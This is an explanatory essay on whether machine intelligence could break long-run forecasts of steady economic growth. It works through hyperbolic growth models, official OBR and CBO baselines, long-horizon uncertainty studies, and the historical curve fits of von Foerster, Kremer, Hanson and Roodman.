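# Could a technological singularity overturn forecasts of steady economic growth?

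## What a singularity would mean for economic growth

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and most long-run forecasters expect growth to stay near that rate. A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence drives technology forward so fast that ordinary expectations about the future fail. For a long time, mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists wrote about it. Economists have joined them over the past decade because some standard growth models produce rates far above 2% once machines can do the work of people.

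### Output and the arithmetic of growth

Economists measure a country's output as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The total for all countries is gross world product (GWP). Output per person is the usual proxy for living standards. Output grows at roughly the sum of the growth rates of output per person and population, so if output per person grows by 2% and population by 1%, output grows by about 3%. World output has grown at roughly 3% a year because population has risen and poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones.

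Output depends on three things: labour, capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and the technology used to combine them. Economists cannot observe technology directly, so they work out how much of the growth in output the extra labour and capital can account for, and call the rest total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Suppose capital earns a third of income and labour two thirds, and that in some year capital grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and output by 3%. The inputs account for a third of 3% plus two thirds of 1%, or about 1.7%. The other 1.3% is TFP growth. The distinction matters because, in the usual models, capital alone cannot keep output per person rising. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that each further machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same, so lasting growth has to come from better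 technology.

Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in output. At 2% a year output doubles in 35 years, at 3% in 23, and at 30% in under three. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses "explosive growth" to mean gross world product growing about ten times faster than today, and the usual threshold is 30% a year. Over 80 years, 2% growth multiplies output by about five, while 30% growth would multiply it by more than a billion, so anyone who takes explosive growth seriously has to think of it as a temporary phase.

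### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The use of the word "singularity" in this subject goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that technology kept accelerating and seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reprints the passage.

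The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the year 2000.

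In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought people could say very little about the time afterwards, and he compared the change to the rise of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded".

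Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, came to the idea from trends in technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the pace of change doubles about every ten years, though people expect it to stay the same. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and called the outcome "a rupture in the fabric of human history". His figure is close to the total for ten decades, the first at twice the 2001 pace and each later one twice as fast as the one before, which is 20,460 years.

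The number is only as reliable as the measure of progress behind it, and Kurzweil relied heavily on computing. Bostrom (2009) objected in *The Future of Humanity* that economic growth is a better index because it includes every innovation that raises productivity and weights each by its economic importance. The doubling time on that index has been about twenty years since the Industrial Revolution, compared with one or two years for computer chips. Economic growth therefore can't be inferred from processor speeds, though the objection leaves open whether a singularity will happen.

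Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and a growth forecaster needs to distinguish three of them. The first, Kurzweil's main sense, is very fast change, which a forecaster could in principle quantify. The second, Vinge's, is a future that nobody can predict. If Vinge is right, no growth forecast for the years beyond the singularity, high or low, deserves much confidence. The third is a mathematical singularity, where a quantity in a model becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg noted that few if any writers think real progress could become infinite in this way.

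Mixing the senses of "singularity" leads to contradictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that people who predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending today's smooth technology curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines are rejecting both Vinge's claim that such a world is unpredictable and Good's claim that progress would speed up once the machines took over the design work.

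### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

How can a model of the economy produce an infinity at all? Exponential growth never does. Its percentage rate is constant, so doubling times stay the same, and output is finite at every date however far ahead one looks. Hyperbolic growth behaves differently because its percentage rate rises with the size of the economy. If y is output, the equation is

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b), with b greater than zero.

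Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = a·y^b. With b = 0.5, an economy that has become four times as large grows twice as fast. And since g depends on y in this way, g itself grows at b times the rate of y, which means that dg/dt = b·g². Starting from an initial growth rate g0, the solution is

g(t) = g0 / (1 − b·g0·t).

The denominator of that fraction shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t* = 1/(b·g0), when the growth rate and output both become infinite. At any earlier time, output is (g/g0)^(1/b) times its starting level.

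The table compares two economies that start out growing at 3% a year, about the pace of the world economy. One has b = 0.5, while the other stays at 3% throughout. Growth compounds continuously in both.

| Year | Growth rate, hyperbolic path | Output, hyperbolic path (start = 1) | Output at a constant 3% (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
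| 50 | 12% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6 |
| 65 | 120% | 1,600 | 7 |

Output in the accelerating economy becomes infinite in year 67. Its growth rate takes 33 years to double from 3% to 6%, then 17 years to reach 12%, then eight to reach 24%. A forecaster would have trouble telling the two economies apart in the early rows. After twenty years they differ in size by about 12%, which an observer could easily attribute to a run of good years. The value of b is illustrative, but researchers have fitted curves of this family to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE.

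A hyperbolic growth model can be useful even though no economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) interprets the blow-up date as a time before which something outside the equation must take over. Exponential models also fail eventually, though less dramatically. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and an exponential describes their growth well until then. A hyperbola might likewise describe several decades well and fail in the last few years before t*. In the example, output has already grown a hundredfold almost seven years before t*.

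The growth rate can also rise without bound but stay finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type I" growth explosion and use "Type II" for infinite output in finite time. A growth rate that starts at 3% and doubles every twenty years is an example of Type I. It passes 30% after 66 years, almost exactly when the hyperbola above reaches infinity. Anyone planning for the next two generations would find the two about equally disruptive, so how soon growth leaves its usual range matters much more to a forecaster than whether the mathematics contains a singularity.

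Aghion and colleagues take Vinge to be predicting Type II and Kurzweil Type I. Kurzweil's own words support their reading of him, since he wrote that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". They are probably wrong about Vinge. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity is lost, and added, "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

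### The argument against simple extrapolation

None of this shows that growth will accelerate. The case against relying on steady-growth forecasts is more modest, and it runs as follows.

1. Long-run forecasters extrapolate: they project the growth of recent decades forward.
2. Extrapolation is sound only while the causes of growth stay the same.
3. Machines that could replace human labour and human research would change those causes.
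4. So the forecasts hold only on condition that such machines do not arrive, or do not come into wide use, within the period of the forecast.

Trammell and Korinek support the second premise with historical evidence. Near-constant growth "is not a fact of nature", they write; it has held in particular countries for about two centuries, but over longer periods the growth rate of the world economy has clearly risen. Arguably, though, the trend has already continued through many changes in its causes. Davidson notes that US output per person has grown at roughly 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only real exception, while Americans went from horses and steam to electricity, cars and computers. This objection has force, and the premise holds up only if "causes" means something more basic than the technology of the day, namely that a limited number of people do the work and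 have the ideas. That has remained true since 1870.

The third premise needs similar care, because machines have been replacing labour throughout those 150 years. Computing is the starkest example. Aghion and colleagues put the gain in computing speed since the Second World War at a factor of about a hundred billion, yet growth has not picked up. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives a reason: "the economy does not run on bits alone". People also need food, energy and care, and cheaper computing does little to relieve shortages of these. The premise is therefore most secure for machines that can take over nearly all essential tasks, including research. Economists disagree about how close to all tasks the machines would have to come, and this question is central to much of the literature.

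Even if the premises hold, they do not determine whether growth would rise or fall. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek found that standard models allow AI to lower the growth rate, even below zero, to raise it once and permanently, as the Industrial Revolution did, or to set off a growth explosion of either type. Bostrom, who takes the singularity hypothesis seriously, warns that Good's feedback loop does not by itself establish an explosion, because the easiest improvements come first and intelligence has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next step. He also separates the claim that a singularity will happen from the claim that it will happen soon, so a person can accept the first claim without changing a forecast to 2060.

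Sceptics can accept the whole argument too. Nordhaus thought productivity would probably "greatly accelerate" if computers could duplicate humans, but he tested American data for signs of an approaching singularity and concluded that it was not near. He disagrees with Kurzweil about how likely computers are to reach that point, and when, which is an empirical question.

### How a forecast could fail

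A singularity would cause much larger errors in forecasts of steady growth than an ordinary slowdown would. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible, and a careful forecaster whose central estimate is 2% already allows for growth of 1%.

Growth could become much faster. In the worked example, a forecast of 3% growth for sixty years would have understated output about seventeenfold. Even a smaller change, such as a single lasting rise in growth from 2% to 6% a year, would leave output after fifty years at about seven times the forecast.

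Growth could also end in catastrophe. Good allowed for this with his proviso that the machine be docile, and Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result. Bostrom separates extinction from the collapse of a civilisation, since survivors of a collapse could rebuild. Growth forecasters have reason to do the same, because a collapse would mean a deep fall in output and perhaps a long recovery, while extinction would leave no output to forecast. The economy could also boom for some years because of the same machines that later destroyed it, so rapid growth would be poor evidence of safety.

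The remaining possibility is that output statistics continue but no longer measure what matters. To add up different goods, statisticians weight them by price, and when relative prices change a great deal, the total depends on which period's prices they use. Suppose people spend 90 on food and 10 on computing. The price of computing then falls to a hundredth of its old level and people buy a hundred times as much, so they still spend 10 on it, while the price and quantity of food stay the same. At the old prices, output has risen from 100 to 1,090, or almost elevenfold. At the new prices, it has risen from 90.1 to 100, or 11%. The usual compromise, a geometric average of the two, gives a factor of about three and a half. Nordhaus points out that influential calculations from the 1980s about which sectors were expanding were biased because they used an old-style index with fixed price weights.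 The discrepancy is small with ordinary price changes, but if some goods became almost free within a few years, a figure of 30% growth could describe very different changes in the economy.

Even an accurate measure of output might become a poor guide to how people live. Workers in industrial countries have long received a roughly constant share of income, so output per person has tracked wages reasonably well. Trammell and Korinek think advanced AI would probably lower that share and might drive it to zero. If most people owned little capital and received no transfers, their incomes could then fall even as output per person doubled every three years.

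## Why forecasters extrapolate, and what they assume

Official forecasters project output from its components rather than extrapolating it directly. Nearly all the extrapolation is in one component, productivity.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the British government's official forecasts, lays out the steps in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), a set of projections to the mid-2070s. It starts with the national population projection and estimates how many people of each age will work. It then adds growth in output per hour to growth in the workforce. Output per hour grows through increases in TFP and in capital for each hour worked. The OBR chooses the growth rate of TFP by judgement, and a growth model then works out the capital. The OBR assumes that TFP grows by 0.8% a year around 2030, and that this rate rises to 1% over ten years and stays there. Output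 per hour then grows by 1.4% a year on average. The workforce hardly grows, so GDP grows at about the same pace, 1.5% after rounding.

Between its 2024 and 2026 reports, the OBR cut its projection of the 2074 population by about 10 million, mostly because the official statisticians now assume less immigration. Its projection of GDP per person for that year barely changed, because it kept the same long-run rate of productivity growth. The forecast of living standards therefore depends almost entirely on that rate, which is based on history, and past rates have varied widely. On the OBR's figures, British output per hour fell slightly between 1761 and 1800. It grew by 3¾% a year from 1946 to 1973, by about 2½% from 1975 to 2007 and by about ½% since the financial crisis. The OBR assumes a long-run rate of 1.5%, between the last two, because it expects the forces holding productivity back to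 persist but not for ever.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, arrives at similar figures. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The CBO's thirty-year projection averages 1.7% and ends at 1.5%, according to a summary by the Peterson Foundation, which campaigns on the national debt. The US administration expects 3.0%, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. For the world as a whole, OECD (2025), the research arm of a group of mostly rich countries, projects that sustainable growth will slow from about 2.9% a year now to 2.1% in the early 2040s and 1.3% in the second half of the century. It expects working-age populations to grow more slowly and emerging economies to run out of easy gains from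 catching up. These bodies therefore expect world growth to slow, but they assume that productivity growth will stay roughly steady in the countries that already have the best technology.

### How the baselines treat AI

The CBO includes a small boost from AI in its forecasts. In its January outlook, CBO (2026) counted the adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) among the influences supporting growth to 2028. For later years, the CBO expects wider adoption to raise productivity while an ageing population slows the growth of the workforce. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year to business-sector TFP growth over the coming decade, which would leave TFP about 1% higher by the end of the decade than without AI. They also report that the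 CBO has published no figure for the years after. Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, said in remarks carried by Columbia Gorge News that he would include a bigger boost if he were writing the forecast now.

The OBR cites estimates that AI will add between under 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In its baseline, TFP growth rises from 0.8% to 1%, partly because of AI and partly because the drag from Brexit fades. It bases its alternative scenarios on past eras. In its most optimistic scenario for productivity, TFP growth returns to the 1.3% of the decades before the financial crisis, and GDP is almost 17% above the baseline after fifty years. If TFP growth instead stayed at the 0.2% of the years since 2009, GDP would be around 35% below the baseline. Dynan and colleagues go further, but even their most dramatic scenario, with mass permanent job losses, adds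 only one percentage point a year to TFP growth.

Forecasters extrapolate partly because of what their projections are for. The CBO publishes a baseline to show Congress where current laws lead, and it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Adding a small chance of something extreme hardly changes a middle estimate, so the 1.8% projection doesn't imply that the CBO thinks explosive growth is impossible. A cautious baseline also makes sense for budgeting, because a government that borrows in expectation of a boom may face a fiscal crisis if growth is only 2%, while an unexpected boom would make its debts easier to pay. But this reason for caution is not evidence about how likely a boom is.

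### How wide the range to 2100 is

The CBO puts about a two-thirds chance on US growth of between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026. If the underlying growth rate is fixed, the average over a century should be fairly predictable, because good and bad years partly cancel out. For example, if growth in single years has a standard deviation of four points around a fixed average, and each year's deviation is independent of the last, the average over 90 years has a standard deviation of 4/√90, or about 0.4 points. But if the underlying rate can drift for decades, as the OBR's eras suggest, the errors stop cancelling.

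Estimating that drift is hard because there are so few long periods to learn from. The years from 1900 to 2017, for example, contain only one complete century. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, designed a method for this problem that reduces a long series to a few weighted averages, which capture its slow swings and leave out the yearly noise. They then work out how average growth over the next 10 to 75 years could relate to those swings under different assumptions about persistence, such as that growth slowly returns to its old average or that the average itself wanders. They make the forecast range wide enough to remain reliable across these assumptions.

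Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined this kind of analysis with a survey. They asked experts on growth for their central estimates of average growth to 2100 and how uncertain they were about it. Both methods showed much more uncertainty than studies of climate damage had assumed. Their main estimate for growth in world output per person between 2010 and 2100 had a median of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, over two and a half times the figure in the simple calculation above. The table converts this estimate into income levels, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve.

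| Average growth per person, 2010–2100 | Position in the range | Output per person in 2100 (2010 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5th percentile | 1.3 |
| 1.0% | 16th percentile | 2.4 |
| 2.1% | median | 6.5 |
| 3.2% | 84th percentile | 17 |
| 3.9% | 95th percentile | 31 |

Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, compensated for the short historical record by using data from many countries, covering GDP per person in 113 of them from 1900 to 2017. Their model treats each country's income as the sum of an unobserved common world path and the country's own gap from that path. Some gaps close within decades, while others change so slowly that a century of data cannot show whether they close at all. The model starts from broad prior assumptions, updates them with the data, and produces a joint probability distribution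 for all the countries over the next hundred years. Pooling the countries gives narrower ranges than studying each one alone, but the uncertainty about growth over a century is still very wide.

Ranges of this kind are wide, but they assign almost no probability to explosive growth. Suppose world output per person grows by 2% a year until 2090 and then by 30% a year for a decade. Growth from 2010 to 2100 then averages 4.8% a year, and the bell curve behind the table gives about one chance in 140 of an average that high or higher. With two decades at 30%, the average is 7.6% and the chance is roughly one in four million. Even one in 140 overstates the chance of a late jump in growth, since steady fast growth could also produce an average of 4.8%.

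These tiny probabilities come from the method and are not evidence against a jump in growth. Statisticians can let the average growth rate drift, but they have to estimate from past data how far it tends to drift, and over the last century it moved by a few percentage points at most. In a hyperbolic economy the drift gets faster, so data from the slow early years would give little warning. The sample also contains no decade in which machines did most of the research. The tiny probabilities therefore hold only if the causes of growth stay much as they were. The surveyed experts did not have to assume this, but they answered before the recent advances in AI. A 2026 survey of economists asked about AI directly.

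### The case for continuity

The best argument for extrapolation is that it has worked. At 2% a year, output per person rises almost twentyfold in 150 years, roughly what happened in the United States. The economist Charles Jones tested the trend in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The result was close to the actual figure, even though his data predated the Depression, the Second World War and the computer.

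Growth may have stayed near 2% through such different technologies because each took over as the gains from earlier inventions ran out. On this view, the trend is made up of contributions from technologies like electricity, cars and computers, and would not have continued without them. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, expects AI to continue the trend in the same way, and Dynan and colleagues allow for the possibility that its boost to productivity will only offset smaller boosts from elsewhere. If so, a forecaster who extends the trend has already included AI, just as a forecaster in 1900 had unknowingly included the transistor.

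The trend in productivity is less smooth. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) point out that US productivity has grown slowly since the early 1970s compared with the previous hundred years, apart from a surge between 1995 and 2004 that came mainly from information technology. That surge is probably the most useful precedent for a sceptic, because a general-purpose technology spread through the whole economy and the faster productivity growth still ended after about a decade.

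Predictions of a break have a poor record by comparison. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Kurzweil wrote in a 2001 essay that the economy "wants" to grow faster than 3.5% a year, the rate policymakers then considered the safe maximum. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, checked this claim in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) and found that US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also said that recessions would probably be shallow and short, but seven years later the US had its deepest recession since the Great Depression.

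In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. His main explanation is that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital goods. The computer he used as a student cost his university $3.1 million in 1963 and added that much to measured output, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds only a few hundred dollars. This explanation has some merit, because measured growth depends heavily on which prices statisticians use. But it is an awkward defence for anyone predicting explosive growth. FAI replies that if GDP missed the gains from computers, it may also miss the gains from AI, which would then not show up as growth or tax revenue.

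Kurzweil's failed forecast is strong evidence against predicting economic growth from trends in computing power. It is much weaker evidence about machines that can replace workers and researchers, because no such machines were in general use between 2002 and 2024. Failed predictions of a one-off event are also weak evidence against it, since any prediction that comes due before the event will fail, even if the event eventually happens. Kurzweil was himself extrapolating, since he wrote just after a boom in which, as he noted, growth had exceeded 5%.

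### Which past to extrapolate

A British forecaster in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous forty years would have expected no growth in output per hour. The OBR's figures show that productivity has risen in every era since. Extrapolation failed at the point in modern history when a correct forecast would have mattered most, and anyone who predicts that steady growth will continue has to explain why the data should start in 1870.

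The probability of an event depends on which past cases it is compared with. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem, and a crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrates it. If n years have passed without a break, the rule puts the chance of at least one break in the next m years at m/(n + m + 1). After 150 years of steady US growth, the chance of a break in the next 75 years is 75/226, or about a third. If the reference class is instead the last 10,000 years, with two breaks (the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution), the same rule gives about 3 chances in 10,000 for each year, or about 2% over the next 75.

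Counting breaks over the longer history therefore makes a break look less likely, but people who appeal to that history usually argue the opposite. They instead fit a curve to the growth rate, which has risen a great deal over those millennia. On that reading, acceleration is normal and the last 150 years are the exception. Depending on the method, the same data can make a break look like a remote possibility or something like the default expectation.

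The years since 1870 have decent statistics, organised research and markets like today's. The longer record has poor statistics, but it includes the only known examples of a lasting change in the pace of growth, which is what is in dispute. I don't expect any refinement of Laplace's rule to settle the matter, since neither period contains machines that do research. It would help to know why growth sped up before, why it then levelled off, and whether AI would alter those causes.

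### Why 2% growth cannot last for ever

Steady growth would also run into physical limits eventually, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the essay *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as it is now (1.02^8,200). Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth of 0.5% a year would only delay the problem, because the economy would reach the same size after about 32,600 years, a short time compared with the age of the human species.

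One objection is that value need not be tied to matter. A good novel uses no more paper than a bad one, and GDP measures what people will pay for goods, so it can grow without using more material. An economy 10^70 times as large need not contain 10^70 times as much of anything, because statisticians measure long-term growth by linking comparisons between neighbouring years. Each comparison requires only that people find this year's goods about 2% better or more plentiful than last year's.

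This weakens the argument, but I don't think it defeats it. For growth to continue indefinitely, people with finite brains and time would have to keep finding large improvements in what a fixed stock of matter and energy can provide, thousands of times in a row. Also, when something becomes almost free, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements add little to overall growth. Growth would then depend on whatever remained scarce, such as land or energy.

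The argument has only a modest bearing on a forecast to 2100. It shows that 2% growth must eventually end, but the end could come at any time in the next several thousand years. If it were equally likely to come in any of the 8,200 years, the chance of its coming within the next 75 would be under 1%. Karnofsky argues that we shouldn't treat the present rate as the natural state of an economy, and that we should also consider explosive growth, stagnation and collapse.

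### Growth that fades towards zero

Population decline could cause stagnation, and it is already partly visible. In the OBR's baseline, the British population peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s and then falls, with deaths exceeding births from 2026 onwards. Many other countries face the same prospect. A smaller population has fewer workers, which lowers total output, and fewer potential researchers, which could slow the growth of output per person.

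A simple model shows how. Let A be the stock of knowledge and N the number of researchers, and suppose that knowledge grows at the rate

g = k·N / A^β.

Here k is a constant and β, the diminishing-returns parameter, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β·g0·t).

This is the formula for hyperbolic growth with the minus sign changed to a plus and β in place of b, so growth dwindles instead of rising to infinity. If β is 3, for illustration, and output per person rises in line with knowledge, growth that starts at 2% a year falls to 0.5% after 50 years and 0.3% after a century. If the number of researchers also falls by 1% a year, knowledge can never exceed (1 + β·g0/0.01)^(1/β) times its starting level, or 1.9 times in this example, so living standards would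 never double again. Jones likewise concluded in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that living standards level off if population keeps shrinking.

Past growth avoided this because the number of researchers kept rising. With β = 3, research effort has to grow by 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years, to hold growth at 2%. Even if their populations stop growing, countries can achieve part of that increase for some decades by moving a larger share of their people into research, and China and India still have many potential scientists to train. Growth near zero is therefore a more plausible forecast for the next century than for the next twenty years.

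The official baselines only partly allow for it. The OBR lets a shrinking population reduce the number of workers, but it keeps TFP growing at 1% a year throughout and makes no explicit adjustment to productivity for ageing. This is defensible for a country of 70 million that takes most of its ideas from abroad, but only if the rest of the world keeps producing them. If the model is roughly right, steady growth is itself a demanding forecast, because it requires research effort to keep rising after the population stops growing.

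## What ten thousand years of output data show

Researchers have fitted growth curves to records of world population and output, some of which go back a million years or more. Several of the curves reach infinity within a few decades of today. The most famous one reaches infinity on an exact date, which has now passed.

### A date for infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They started from a property of exponential growth. If two separate groups each grow by 1% a year, so does their total, which implies that neither group affects the other. But real people compete for food and land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. If the copying matters more, a bigger population should grow faster.

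Their equation was the hyperbolic one, with a free exponent for how strongly the growth rate depends on size. The best-fitting exponent was about 1, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, so the growth rate rises in proportion to population. The solution is then simply

N = C / (t* − t),

where N is population, C is about 180 billion person-years and t* is the date at which population becomes infinite. The data put t* in 2026. The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains: it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's best-known line was in the same spirit: "Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve. They will be squeezed to death."

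The table compares the curve with the population figures in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), which come from standard sources.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24 | 7.6 |

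For about a third of a century, the forecast looked reasonable and, if anything, too low. It did better than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). But the population growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, while the curve required it to keep rising. Actual growth had fallen below the curve's rate by the mid-1970s, and the forecast population exceeded the actual population from around 1995. On 13 November 2026, the world had a little over eight billion people.

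The paper's curve fitted two thousand years of data but did not predict a change less than ten years away. The model did not include the cause of that change. Population had been growing because better medicine, hygiene and food kept more children alive, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, and contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Demographers call this shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. The United Nations now projects that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

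### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee, proposed an explanation for why growth sped up. More people have more ideas, and each idea can raise output everywhere because any number of people can use it at once. Higher output then feeds more people.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that land is fixed and output is A·N^α, where A is technology, N is population and α is below 1, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Families grow until output per person falls to subsistence, as Thomas Malthus argued. Population then settles at the number that current technology can feed, and a 1% improvement in technology supports 1/(1 − α) per cent more people. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, technology grows at the rate k·N, where k is a constant. Population therefore grows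 at the rate k·N/(1 − α), which is proportional to its own size. This gives an economic explanation for von Foerster's curve.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. For each interval between estimates, he compared the growth rate with the population at the start. Roodman reports that on the data up to 1960, the exponent relating growth rate to population was 1.22, so when population doubled, its growth rate slightly more than doubled. The link from output to population matters most for forecasting, because the acceleration should last only as long as extra output leads to extra people. The data behind this estimate stop just before the worldwide fall in fertility.

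### Growth in steps

The same long record can also be read as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described two million years of world output this way in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In the version he preferred (revised in 2000), the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years. Farming, which took over around 4900 BCE, doubled every 909 years, and industry doubles every 6.3 years. The model has one parameter for each transition that sets how abrupt it is. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour and replaced it quickly. Industry and farming helped each other, so that transition has been slow, and Hanson thought it was still under way.

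The staircase model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is a little unfair to the hyperbola, which has only two or three adjustable numbers, while the staircase model has eight.

Hanson estimated that if the next growth mode speeds growth up by as much as the earlier ones did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At one doubling a fortnight, output would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate" of the doubling time, but the precision comes from his choice of model. His alternative model, with four modes and an error of 1.8%, gives a next doubling time between less than three weeks and four years. There have been too few past transitions to place much confidence in either range.

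The preferred version also predicted that industry's contribution would overtake farming's in 2020. Under its formula, total growth would then be the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output actually doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. It has never grown at the industrial mode's own rate of about 11%.

Hanson's interpretation of the steps is more useful than his numbers. A new mode starts as a small sector that grows fast inside the old economy, and total growth changes only once that sector is large. In 1750, for example, world output took around a century to double, but the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. If a new sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every two years while everything else grows at 3%, total growth is still below 4% after ten years, so anyone watching only the total would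 see little change. Total growth then passes 6% after 15 years and reaches 19% after 22.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbola to gross world product. His preferred series has 35 observations. It starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all (in 1990 dollars), and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

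Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated the gaps between curve and data as errors. In Roodman's model chance is part of the history. At each moment

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock,

where Y is gross world product, s and δ are constants, and B is the hyperbolic exponent, so growth is exponential apart from the shocks if B is zero. A shock also changes everything that follows, since a plague that shrinks the economy delays the inventions a larger economy would have made. The model therefore gives a whole distribution of possible histories. Some simulated worlds that start in 10,000 BCE take off by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE.

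Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output grows to about three and a half times its previous level. The exponential version is clearly inconsistent with the data. Starting from 2019, the fitted model makes an infinite economy practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make this outcome merely possible.

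*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a test of how well the model predicts what actually happened. Roodman fitted the model only to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths forward to 1820, and found that the true figure was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated this for other dates, each time using only earlier data. The results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, which for any three given dates should happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The four results since 1990 were all low. So the model underestimates the Industrial Revolution and then overestimates recent growth, although the whole series looks smooth on a suitably scaled graph.

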